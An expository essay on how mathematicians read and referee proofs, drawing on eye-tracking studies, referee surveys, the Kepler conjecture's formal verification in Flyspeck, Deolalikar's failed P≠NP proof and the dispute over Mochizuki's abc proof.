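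The Loughborough recordings of eye movements suggested that mathematicians do not skim a proof before reading it closely. A reader who skims should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians on average first looked at it halfway through their reading time. One said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so. Weber's earlier recordings of participants thinking aloud as they read showed no one skimming first either.

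Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that an average can hide the readers who did skim, and that these proofs were too short to need skimming. They looked at each reading separately and concluded that half of the mathematicians had finished a first pass through argument 5 within the first 30% of their reading time.

Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that their critics were reading too much into single glances. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return until 51%. A blink or head movement can produce such a data point. Skimming requires reaching the end early, but one early glance at the end doesn't show that someone has skimmed. When Inglis and Alcock examined the full recordings for argument 5, the fastest first pass took around 30% of the reading time, which is slow for a skim.

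Inglis and Alcock accepted the criticism about length. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), they asked ten mathematicians to choose a research paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the participants spent between 17 and 65 minutes on them. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten readings met that definition. If 92% of mathematicians skimmed on such occasions, the chance of finding no skimmers among ten would be about one in a hundred billion.

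Five of the ten readers read more or less straight through, and three read through and then went back over certain sections. Another did not understand the introduction and never got far beyond the first few pages. The tenth took so many notes that he or she often looked away from the screen.

The eye-tracking evidence is good evidence that mathematicians don't usually race to the end of a paper before reading it properly. It is much weaker evidence about whether they think about a proof as a whole, because an eye tracker records where people look, but not why or how critically. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that mathematicians may use "skim" for something slower than anyone had assumed. A mathematician might count an hour-long reading as a skim and read line by line later, or not at all.

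The layout of a research paper may also make skimming unnecessary, because a reader who starts at the beginning meets the main ideas before the details. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, describes the usual pattern, in which the abstract and half the introduction are written for a broad audience, an overview for specialists follows, and the details come last.

The ten mathematicians were reading as if to write a short review summarising the paper, so people hunting for errors might behave differently. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) make this less likely in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*. They found negligible differences between people's eye movements when told to check a proof and when told to understand it.

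The dispute over skimming shows that mathematicians can be sincerely mistaken about how they read. This matters for research on refereeing because most of what researchers know about it comes from what mathematicians say they do.

### What referees check

A mathematics journal typically sends a paper to one referee, who knows who wrote it. According to *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010), editors seldom give instructions beyond a deadline, because they assume that referees know what to do. But some referees regard checking the proofs as their main task, while others leave correctness to the author.

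*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) summarises three small studies of refereeing. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, only about half of whom expected referees to check every detail of a proof. About half thought that referees did such checks well, and they thought that top journals did better than middling ones. Mejía-Ramos and Weber asked 54 mathematicians how they refereed. Some checked everything, and some trusted certain authors. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically did not check every detail. They compared a paper's results with what they already knew and saved close reading for results that looked surprising or suspicious.

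Greiffenhagen's own, much larger study draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and other documents. The editors worked mainly for highly ranked journals, so his account probably describes more careful refereeing than usual. Even at these journals, referees typically do not read proofs line by line. They often know where the key places in an argument are, check those in detail, and look harder at anything suspicious.

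The editors also told Greiffenhagen that referees rarely find a straightforward mistake. More often they reach a passage they can't follow and ask the author to explain it. The author usually tries to fill the gap, often succeeds, and occasionally has to withdraw the paper. Lean's "unsolved goals" message is similar to a referee's question, but it appears at every gap rather than only at the ones that look doubtful.

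Referees can also try examples. In 2008, Weber observed that when his participants couldn't see why a step followed, they sometimes tested particular cases or made up an informal argument instead of deriving it. Testing cases is a very good way to reject a step, because one counterexample is enough, and 9 is one for the false line in argument 6. Examples that work are a weaker reason to accept a step, because a false claim can hold for the first few numbers anyone tries.

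Reputation affects how much of this work a referee does. Geist and colleagues quote an interview in which a mathematician described receiving a 50-page paper by somebody famous. The argument seems plausible, the referee is unsure whether any remaining doubt is just ignorance, and there is other work to do, so the referee is tempted to believe the paper and leave responsibility for it with the author. Greiffenhagen's editors describe using reputation more selectively. They count a good record only in the areas where the author earned it, and they hold a history of sloppy papers against the next one. When the American Mathematical Society tried to hide authors' names from referees in the 1970s, some mathematicians objected that this would make refereeing impossible. The society dropped the idea and introduced it at two of its journals almost fifty years later.

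The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson was harsher, writing in an opinion piece quoted by Geist and colleagues that he thought most papers in most refereed journals were not really refereed. He described someone reading the introduction, glancing at the proofs and recommending publication if everything seemed fine. He gave no count, but his complaint is hard to dismiss because referees' reports are confidential and readers cannot tell how carefully anyone checked a particular paper.

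Some papers get far more attention. Two referees spent a summer on Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with daily emails to Wiles, and the proof of the Kepler conjecture had twelve referees. Top journals first ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance and send it for full review only if those are favourable (Greiffenhagen 2023).

Editors accept that some errors will get through, and they rely on later readers to find the ones in important papers. But Geist and colleagues point out that many mathematicians cite published theorems without reading the proofs, so a new result may depend on the refereeing of the papers it cites and of the papers those cite. Reading the proof is sometimes impractical. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces takes up 1,728 pages, and Hales wrote that he would consider himself very fortunate to work through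 it in a year.

### How many published papers contain errors?

People often say that a third of published mathematics papers contain errors. The figure appears in *How to Write a Proof*, a 1990s essay by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who wanted mathematicians to write in a more structured way. He wrote that as many as a third might contain serious mistakes, and he described the evidence as anecdotal.

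A higher figure, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, has an equally weak basis. Philip Davis reported in 1972 that a former editor of Mathematical Reviews had told him this, but as Greiffenhagen notes, Davis added that the editor was speaking somewhat in jest. The nearest thing to a count is a 1935 book by Maurice Lecat, which lists about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. The book proves that errors get into print, but it can't give an error rate because it leaves out the papers that people checked and found correct, as well as the errors that nobody has noticed.

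It is also unclear what these figures measure. A "flawed" paper might contain a misprint, a gap that its author could fill in an afternoon, or a false theorem. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* argues that the most common case may be a true theorem with a faulty proof, and that some faults appear only because standards have changed. For example, when David Hilbert found gaps in Euclid's proofs, the theorems were still true. Both a third and a half could be too high or too low, depending on which of these problems count as flaws.

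A proper estimate would need a random sample of papers, readers who checked every step, and an agreed definition of an error. Neither Lamport's figure nor Davis's comes from a study like that. They show that experienced people believe errors are common, which agrees with what the editors told Greiffenhagen, but we shouldn't use them to calculate how likely a given theorem is to be wrong.

### Why people miss slips, and how they find serious flaws

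The mathematicians who rejected all three flawed arguments at Loughborough spent roughly two minutes on each proof, and no proof had more than about nine lines. In the later study, the longest paper had 53 pages, and no reading took more than 65 minutes. Those participants were not refereeing, and a conscientious referee would take much longer. But few people can give every line of a research paper the attention that a nine-line proof gets, so someone who checks individual steps very well may still miss an invalid one in a long paper.

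Informal proofs also require readers to fill in missing reasons, and readers do this partly from expectation. Someone who already believes a step will look for a reason it is true, and may settle for one the author never had in mind or for a few examples. A false statement that closely resembles a familiar true one is therefore especially likely to go unnoticed. A referee who trusts the author is also more likely to blame confusion on his or her own ignorance, when it may be the only visible sign of an error.

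Yet each of these habits saves effort and lets a referee concentrate on the places where a serious flaw is most likely. Comparing a result with known facts can be enough to reject a proof, as with the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If good mathematicians have failed for decades to solve a problem, a correct proof probably contains something new, and a referee who knows the field can go straight to it. Even an author's reputation is some evidence, since some people make more mistakes than others.

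It is not known how often referees notice serious flaws this way. The experiments mostly tested whether readers could recognise a bad step in a textbook-sized proof, and none used a long proof with a hopeless strategy. Nobody planted an error in a research paper and counted how many referees found it. The evidence that referees are good at sensing serious flaws therefore comes mainly from mathematicians' own accounts, and such accounts proved unreliable about skimming. Greiffenhagen's collection of reports helps somewhat because it records what referees wrote at the time, but it can't include the flaws they missed.

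Granville defends the present system on different grounds. He accepts that some proofs will be wrong because nobody checks the details carefully, and suggests that the plan of a proof may matter most, because other mathematicians can learn and reuse it. An experienced reader can usually reconstruct the details. This argument is reasonable for slips that an expert could repair, but less reassuring when the theorem depends on a detail that everyone skipped.

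## The Kepler conjecture: twelve referees, then a machine

Twelve expert referees spent years checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify every step. A proof assistant later accepted a rewritten version.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of three-dimensional space than the one in a pyramid of cannonballs, continued in every direction. This arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

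### Reducing the problem to a few balls

Hales first had to reduce the problem to one ball and its neighbours, because a computer cannot try every arrangement of infinitely many balls. A ball's cell is the region closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. If every ball has radius 1, each cell in the cannonball packing has volume 4√2 (about 5.66) and the ball inside has volume 4π/3 (about 4.19), so the density is about 74%.

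If no packing could contain a smaller cell, the conjecture would follow at once. This approach works for discs in the plane but fails in three dimensions, because a ball's neighbours can be arranged so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron with a volume of about 5.55. Regular dodecahedra do not fill space, so there must be looser regions nearby, and the proof has to show that these always offset the tight ones.

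Hales therefore attaches a correction to each cell, which can be positive or negative. The volume plus the correction must always be at least 4√2. The corrections for all balls with centres within distance r of a fixed point must also add up to at most a constant times r², so over a large region the negative corrections nearly offset the positive ones. Let N be the number of those centres, in a packing with no room for another ball. Adding up over the N cells gives

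4√2 · N ≤ total volume of the cells + total of the corrections ≤ (4/3)πr³ + (a constant times r²).

Dividing by 4√2 gives N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr² for some constant c. A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so N/r³ is essentially the density. This ratio is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches 0 as r grows.

The hard part is proving that suitable corrections exist. In the version that Hales later formalised, much of the work goes into proving one inequality, that the scores of a ball's near neighbours never add up to more than 12. A neighbour scores 1 if it touches the central ball, with its centre at distance 2, and the score falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. In the cannonball packing each ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12. The 1998 proof used a more complicated local rule, but both versions work by contradiction, using a computer to eliminate every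 possible cluster that breaks the rule.

The computer work has three parts. First, a program lists the possible shapes of a bad cluster. Hales represented the neighbouring balls as points, joined those that were close together, and proved that the resulting graph must satisfy many conditions. He called graphs that satisfy these conditions tame, and his 1998 list had more than 5,000.

Other programs then show that no real balls fit any graph on the list. They replace the complicated constraints on distances and angles with weaker linear ones, which are much easier to test. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) give a small example in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Suppose that x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3. If we write y for x² and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4, then x + y is at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible.

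The proof also relies on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot prove them because it rounds its results. Interval arithmetic can, because it replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, such as 3.14 and 3.15 for π. Sometimes the bounds are too wide to prove an inequality. For x between 1 and 2, the simplest method puts x − arctan x between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not show that it is positive. A better approximation puts it between 0.108 and 0.927, which does. When a better approximation is not enough, the program splits the range of x into smaller pieces and tries again.

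### What the referees could certify

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. According to the editors' foreword to the full version, quoted in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The reviewers checked many specific assertions in detail, with some computer experiments, and found them essentially correct in every case. They became strongly convinced that the approach was sound and that it reduced the conjecture to calculations of manageable size.

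The referees could not check every step reliably. The foreword attributes this to a complicated tree of cases and a large number of inequalities "having little internal structure". In a list of a thousand such inequalities, each one has to be true and few look more suspicious than the rest, so a referee has no key places to concentrate on.

The programs were even harder to check. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines of code, and Ferguson had separately written 137,000 lines, many of them copied from one place to another. Some calculations were hard even to find. In interval arithmetic, a program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and the original code changed the processor's rounding direction at least 400 times. One missing change could make a supposedly guaranteed bound wrong. According to the 2009 revision, the referees gave only a "passing glance" to the program that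 listed the tame graphs, although it was just over 2,000 lines long.

In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that the referees eventually "became exhausted and quit". *Geometrie der Zahlen. Ein Überblick* (2016), a German survey, reports that they were 99% convinced. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors announced a policy for computer-assisted proofs under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

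The referees trusted the proof's plan but couldn't vouch for its details, which fits Thurston's description of mathematicians quite well. They also said openly which of the two they had checked.

### Why more readers may not help

Even a careful reader is more likely to miss an error in a long manuscript than in a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that a manuscript contains ten errors and a reader misses each with probability 0.05. The reader finds all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and so misses at least one about 40% of the time. If a second reader works independently, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that they both miss at least one of the same errors is about 2.5%.

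A longer manuscript usually has more errors. With 200 errors, the same two readers would miss at least one about 39% of the time. A third independent reader would bring this back down to about 2.5%, and twelve would miss almost nothing. Yet the Kepler proof was published with a gap in one of its hardest arguments.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. Suppose instead that one error in twenty is of a kind that no reader notices, and that every reader notices the rest. Each reader still misses 5% of errors on average, and a manuscript with ten errors still has about a 40% chance of keeping at least one, but adding readers no longer reduces that chance.

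Real readers fall between these extremes. Referees in the same field have similar training, so the same false statement is likely to look familiar to all of them. They tend to trust the same authors and skip the same "routine" passages. The Eötvös reviewers also worked in a seminar, where a mistaken explanation could satisfy the whole room, though one person's doubt could also make everyone look again. If all the referees only glance at a program, having twelve of them instead of two makes little difference.

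### Flyspeck

Hales became frustrated with the delay, and in January 2003 he announced a project to formalise the proof. He called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The project finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years. Its main groups were in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and 22 people signed the official account. The formal proof has about half a million lines, most of them in HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of only a few hundred lines.

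| Part of the proof | What the team formalised | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | The geometry, and the deduction of the conjecture from the computer results | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | A complete list of 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 cases | HOL Light | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Several hundred inequalities, split into more than 23,000 | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours |

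The list of graphs is longer than in 1998 because the team formalised a different version of the proof. Hales had started by expanding his original text, which grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up space, and Hales rewrote the proof around it. The new text was shorter but left more cases to the computer. Hales recalls that until shortly before the end, improving the mathematics always helped the project more than formalising what he already had.

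Hales and colleagues report that the project corrected hundreds of small errors. The errata that Hales and his co-authors published in 2009 include examples of errors in the original. The number 0.02274 appeared as 0.2274, and the definition of one constant had dropped out of the published version. One lemma incorrectly stated that a bound followed directly from an earlier theorem, and fixing it required a new argument and further calculations.

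The most significant error was a missing case in what Hales calls the main estimate. The original proof simplifies a cluster by sliding groups of balls without changing the quantities it needs to bound, but it did not address the possibility that another ball might block the movement. The 2009 revision proves in about thirteen pages that this never happens, so the error was benign in Calude and colleagues' terms.

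People found this gap, without the help of a program, while preparing the blueprint, a more detailed text that Hales wrote as a plan for the formal proof. They read with a different aim from a referee's, because every step had to be explicit enough for someone else to formalise. Some of the benefit of formalisation therefore came before the kernel had checked anything. The twelve referees had missed the gap, though a patient referee could in principle have found it.

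Formalisation also exposed a bug in the old program for listing graphs. The 1998 proof did not use the faulty part, so its list was still correct, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the blueprint. A missing graph is serious because a real counterexample could have had that shape.

Hales and colleagues point out that they formalised the blueprint, not the 1998 proof, so they cannot claim that the original text or its code is free of errors. The theorem is the same, so for most purposes the distinction doesn't matter. It would matter to anyone using Flyspeck to estimate how reliable the referees were, because some of the hundreds of errors may have entered while Hales was rewriting the proof.

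### What people still had to check

The formal statement in HOL Light differs noticeably from Kepler's claim. It represents a packing as a set V of points, the centres of the balls, with any two of them at least 2 apart. In ordinary notation, the theorem is:

For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, V has at most πr³/√18 + cr² points within distance r of the origin.

Hales deliberately kept the statement simple, so that readers would have fewer definitions to check. It contains no balls, volumes or limits, and it does not mention the face-centred cubic packing. In the original papers he had defined density as a limit over larger and larger containers, and Hales and colleagues say openly that they replaced this with a count inside a finite container. A reader has to recover the usual conjecture by dividing by r³ and letting r grow, and has to confirm that balls crossing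 the container's edge make no difference in the limit and that the cannonball packing has density π/√18. These arguments are short but informal.

The team made part of this easier by proving a separate theorem about the definitions. It confirms, for example, that the formal square root of a non-negative number is non-negative and gives back the number when squared. A program can therefore provide evidence that formal definitions match their intended meaning, but a person still has to decide which properties to test and whether they are enough.

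In the formal statement, the constant c can depend on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, treat this as a clear case of a formal statement that differs from the intended one, which they say needs a single constant for all packings. They cite Scharf (2017), *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, but she says that Hales's bound does imply the Kepler conjecture.

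Scharf is right. The conjecture concerns the density of each packing. For any given packing, c is fixed, so c/r approaches zero as r grows, however large c is. A different packing may need a larger c, but the same argument applies.

A different question, how many balls can fit in a container of a given size, requires a single constant for all packings. If c could be arbitrarily large for different packings, the theorem would give no common limit for a container of radius 1,000. Scharf went through the proofs in Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings* and calculated a constant that works for every packing. Hales gives its value as 24,373 and notes that it is not the best possible. With this value, c/r is larger than the 26% of space that the densest packing leaves empty until r reaches about 94,000, so for smaller containers the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

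The formal theorem is therefore weaker than it could have been, but it is strong enough for the conjecture. Hales and colleagues had written two years before Scharf's paper that one constant would work for all packings and that they had formalised only the weaker version.

Hales worries more about the step where the proof passes from Isabelle to HOL Light. The Munich group proved in Isabelle that the list of tame graphs is complete, and the HOL Light proof uses this result as an assumption. Someone translated the statement by hand. If the translator had left out a condition, the statement assumed in HOL Light would have differed from the one proved in Isabelle, and both programs would still have accepted their parts. Hales calls this translation the "weakest link" in the project. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Alexey Solovyev took steps towards repeating the Isabelle part in HOL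 Light, but Hales still describes the merger of the two parts as unfinished.

### Can people believe a proof that nobody reads?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave a reason to doubt that a project like Flyspeck could convince anyone. According to Kallel and El Louadi's summary, they argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach, generalise and use it. In their view, formal verifications of computer programs are too long, mechanical and unreadable to go through this process, so they cannot earn the same belief.

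Flyspeck is a good test because its formal proof is far too long for anyone to read as mathematics, and twelve experts had already scrutinized the 1998 proof for years without being able to certify it. The formal proof covered the parts they could not fully check, the long calculations and the code. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the official account in 2017. Hales reports that at least three parties, including an anonymous referee, had run every part of the verification, so at least some of that referee's work was running the proof rather than reading it.

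This counts against the claim that an unreadable proof cannot convince people. But it is imperfect evidence, because the original referees were already almost convinced. Flyspeck removed the remaining doubt about a theorem that most of them expected to be true, which is easier than persuading people of something surprising.

People also did a lot of reading around the formal proof. Experts have examined HOL Light's small kernel closely, and Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in another system, HOL Zero. Hales published the mathematics as a book. Each lemma in it has a seven-letter code that also appears in the formal proof, so a reader can move between the two. Mathematicians have also reused the work. For example, the inequality about scores adding up to at most 12 helped settle two other open problems in geometry.

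Much of the social process moved to things people could read, such as the kernel, the formal statement and the book. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong if they meant that people must read every step before they can reasonably believe a result. Their argument holds up better for the formal statement, because rerunning the proof cannot show that the statement is the right one.

The same is true of what people learn from a proof. The formal theorem doesn't include a constant that works for every packing, so Scharf had to look for one in the argument. She read the lemmas that affected the constant and skipped the one Hales had proved by computer, because she could see that it didn't.

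## Flaws found without reading every line

The Kepler referees trusted a plan whose details they could not fully check. In August 2010, by contrast, many computer scientists doubted the plan of a claimed proof that P differs from NP before anyone had shown which step was false. Within about a week, hardly anyone but its author still defended it. Some readers of Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture also thought its strategy could not work, but that dispute has lasted since 2012.

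### The claim that P differs from NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. According to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes about 10,000 calculations, but the fastest known way of finding a suitable route through 100 cities takes more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up the miles. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof either way.

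A standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each involving three variables, and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, so proving that P differs from NP amounts to proving that no such method exists.

Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, claimed in a manuscript of about 100 pages to have proved that P is not equal to NP. Richard Lipton introduced the claim to readers of his blog on 8 August in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal to NP* (2010). Lipton was one of three computer scientists who had argued in 1979 that people come to believe theorems through a social process.

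Deolalikar started from a theorem by Moshe Vardi and Neil Immerman about structures whose elements come in a fixed order. A polynomial-time program can compute a relation on such a structure exactly when a certain kind of formula can define it. These formulas can build up a relation in stages, for example by listing the stations one stop from home, then those one stop further, and so on until the list stops growing. Deolalikar combined this theorem with findings from statistical physics about random k-SAT, the version of the problem with k variables in each condition. When there are nearly as many conditions as the variables can satisfy, the solutions fall into a huge number of separate clusters. He argued that if P equalled NP, the solutions would have a simpler structure than this.

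### Easy problems as a test

XOR-SAT looks much like 3-SAT, but each condition specifies whether the number of true variables is odd or even. Suppose that we want to satisfy these four conditions:

- an odd number of x, y and z are true
- an odd number of x, y and w are true
- an odd number of z, u and v are true
- an even number of w, u and v are true

Every variable appears in exactly two conditions, so the four counts must add up to an even number. But three odd numbers and one even number add up to an odd number, so we know the conditions have no solution without trying all 64 combinations. Lipton (2010) points out in *The P≠NP Proof Is One Week Old* that XOR-SAT conditions are linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0, so a computer can solve them in polynomial time.

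Yet the solutions of random XOR-SAT problems can also form separate clusters. If clusters were enough to rule out a polynomial-time method, Deolalikar's argument would prove that XOR-SAT is hard, which is false. The same test applies to 2-SAT, another easy problem, in which each condition has only two variables. "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, and a program can follow such consequences until it reaches a contradiction or runs out of them.

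The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called this the simplest sanity check for any attempted proof that P differs from NP. He writes in *The ethics of scientific betting* that Deolalikar answered pointed questions about the problem with vague promises to deal with it in a later draft. Aaronson was so confident the proof was wrong that he promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the Clay prize if it turned out to be right.

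This is a global objection, like testing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on n = 2. It was less conclusive, because Deolalikar could still reply that his argument used some property of k-SAT that XOR-SAT lacks. Lipton wrote that the paper promised such a distinction but that no convincing one was evident.

### Five days to a false step

On 9 August, a day after the first post, Lipton's *Issues in the Proof That P≠NP* (2010) collected the objections. Cris Moore had objected that Deolalikar's paper might be about the wrong range of random k-SAT problems. By 10 August, Timothy Gowers, Terence Tao and other prominent researchers were helping to organise the checking, and some of them suggested a wiki, according to Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar's Proof That P≠NP* (2010).

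On 11 August 2010, Lipton's *Deolalikar Responds to Issues About His P≠NP Proof* included a provisional verdict that the proof would not work after minor changes, and probably not after major ones either, unless someone added substantial new ideas. The verdict left open whether the general strategy could prove anything interesting. This is more useful than "invalid" because it distinguishes an error in the manuscript from a hopeless approach.

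The logician Alasdair Urquhart had by then read the whole paper. At least three quarters of it was general remarks or known material, which he had no complaint about. Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, wrote that Section 7, which contained the actual proof, never clearly defined its key notion and gave no proof of the crucial Proposition 7.6. Anyone trying to formalise the paper would have had to stop there too, without a clear definition or a proof to translate.

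Immerman, whose theorem Deolalikar had started from, sent him a letter describing two flaws in the logical part of the proof, and Lipton published it on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010). Deolalikar's argument followed how far information could spread at each stage of building up a relation. This only makes sense if most elements are far apart, and a complete ordering makes every element a neighbour of every other. He therefore used a weaker relation than an ordering, and formulas that build up sets of single elements instead of relations between several. These restricted formulas don't cover every polynomial-time computation, although he thought they did, so his argument could show at most that SAT is hard for some weaker kind of program. This may also explain the trouble with XOR-SAT, since a weaker kind of program might be unable to solve it.

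A specialist in logic could check Immerman's point without knowing anything about random k-SAT. Four days had passed since Lipton's first post.

Lipton (2011) reports in *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* that Deolalikar still believed he had a proof and said referees were checking an expanded version, which he would not make public. The dispute ended anyway because everyone else could examine the faulty step themselves.

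Few manuscripts get this much attention. According to a retrospective in Communications of the ACM, hundreds of thousands of people were interested and hundreds wrote thoughtful comments. The episode is good evidence of what many expert readers can do when they drop their other work, but weaker evidence of what one referee would have noticed.

### Barriers

Lipton receives claimed solutions to famous problems all the time. In *Proof Checking* (2020), he compares them to perpetual motion machines. Nobody studies every gear and lever of such a machine to find out why it fails, because thermodynamics already rules it out. The closest equivalent for P versus NP is a set of theorems known as barriers. Each barrier shows that a whole family of methods cannot settle the question, so a reader can ask how a new proof gets past it before checking the proof's details.

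The oldest barrier is relativisation, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay discovered in 1975. They considered programs that can consult an oracle, a device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. Many standard arguments don't depend on how programs work internally, so they still hold when every program can consult an oracle. Such an argument cannot prove that P differs from NP, because it would also prove that they differ with the first oracle, which makes them equal.

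Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. A common strategy for proving that P ≠ NP is to find a property that no easily computed function has, then show that the function for some NP problem has it. If an efficient program can recognise the property and a good share of all functions have it, the program could distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom ones used in cryptography, which are easy to compute but look random. Most cryptographers believe that this is impossible, though no one has proved it. A proof's reliance on such a property is therefore strong evidence against it, as long as the cryptographers are right.

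Some arguments avoid relativisation by turning logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson let programs consult a polynomial version of the oracle as well, and showed that the known versions of this technique still could not separate P from NP. They called this barrier algebrisation.

Lipton wants authors to state at the start how they get past the barriers, which would save readers a lot of time. He also says that an attempt without a clear high-level plan is bound to run into a barrier. That is too strong, because a badly organised proof can still be correct. But a missing plan is a good reason to stop reading when there are many other manuscripts to check.

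### The abc conjecture and Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 5 = 9, r is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, r is only 2 × 3 = 6. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than r. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

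In 2012, Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers, about 600 pages in total, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and most number theorists could not follow the vocabulary. Several who persisted got stuck at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which contains the inequality that the rest of the proof needs. Mochizuki derives the corollary rather quickly from Theorem 3.11. Peter Scholze, a number theorist at Bonn, wrote in 2017 that he had got stuck there shortly after the papers came out and still could not follow the logic.

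*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified account of the idea. Raising numbers to a fixed power N preserves products but not sums. For example, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. Mochizuki joins two copies of a number system so that x in one copy corresponds to xᴺ in the other, which makes their multiplication match but not their addition. He measures size by a logarithm called the height, so raising a number to the Nth power multiplies its height by N.

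The theory is supposed to reconstruct enough of each copy's addition to compare the two heights on a common footing. If h is the height of a certain curve associated with the numbers a, b and c, the comparison gives roughly

N · h ≤ h + C,

where C is an error that the theory keeps small. It follows that h is at most C/(N − 1). With N = 10 and C = 90, for instance, h can be no more than 10. Limits of this kind on h lead to the abc conjecture.

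### What Scholze and Stix reported

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, a number theorist at Frankfurt, spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They left convinced that there was no proof, and said so in a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. The copies in the theory have the same structure, so Scholze and Stix saw no reason to keep them apart. Once they treated the copies as the same and measured everything on one consistent scale, the factor N disappeared. In the simplified version above, the inequality becomes h ≤ h + C, which is true of every height and so puts no limit on it. They did not think small changes could fix the argument.

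James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and shares these concerns, offers an analogy in the comments on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025). In it, someone takes a line of code with a syntax error and puts the left side on one computer and the right side on another so that no error message appears, while Scholze and Stix run the whole line on one computer.

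Scholze later added, in a 2020 comment that Lipton quotes, that nothing like Mochizuki's approach could work, because an earlier theorem by Mochizuki himself contradicts the claims that might have given it a chance.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had refuted a theory of their own making. He argues that the two copies must stay distinct because the method uses only what they share, their multiplication and certain symmetry groups, to describe both kinds of addition at once. In his view, identifying the copies removes the situation the theory is about, so the resulting collapse is expected and does not count against the theory. He considers the logic of the disputed passage "very simple and elementary" for those who have studied the papers. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) still discusses the identification of copies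 as a mathematical misunderstanding.

The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers on 5 February 2020 and published them in 2021. Jiji Press' *Mochizuki's Proof of Big Math Proposition OK'd for Publication* reports that the review took eight years. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Acceptance changed few minds, and according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field still regards the conjecture as open. In 2023 a Japanese businessman, Nobuo Kawakami, offered 140 million yen for a paper showing a flaw in the proof. The rules in Woit's *Million Dollar Prize for Scholze and Stix* (2023) require a peer-reviewed paper and make Kawakami the only judge.

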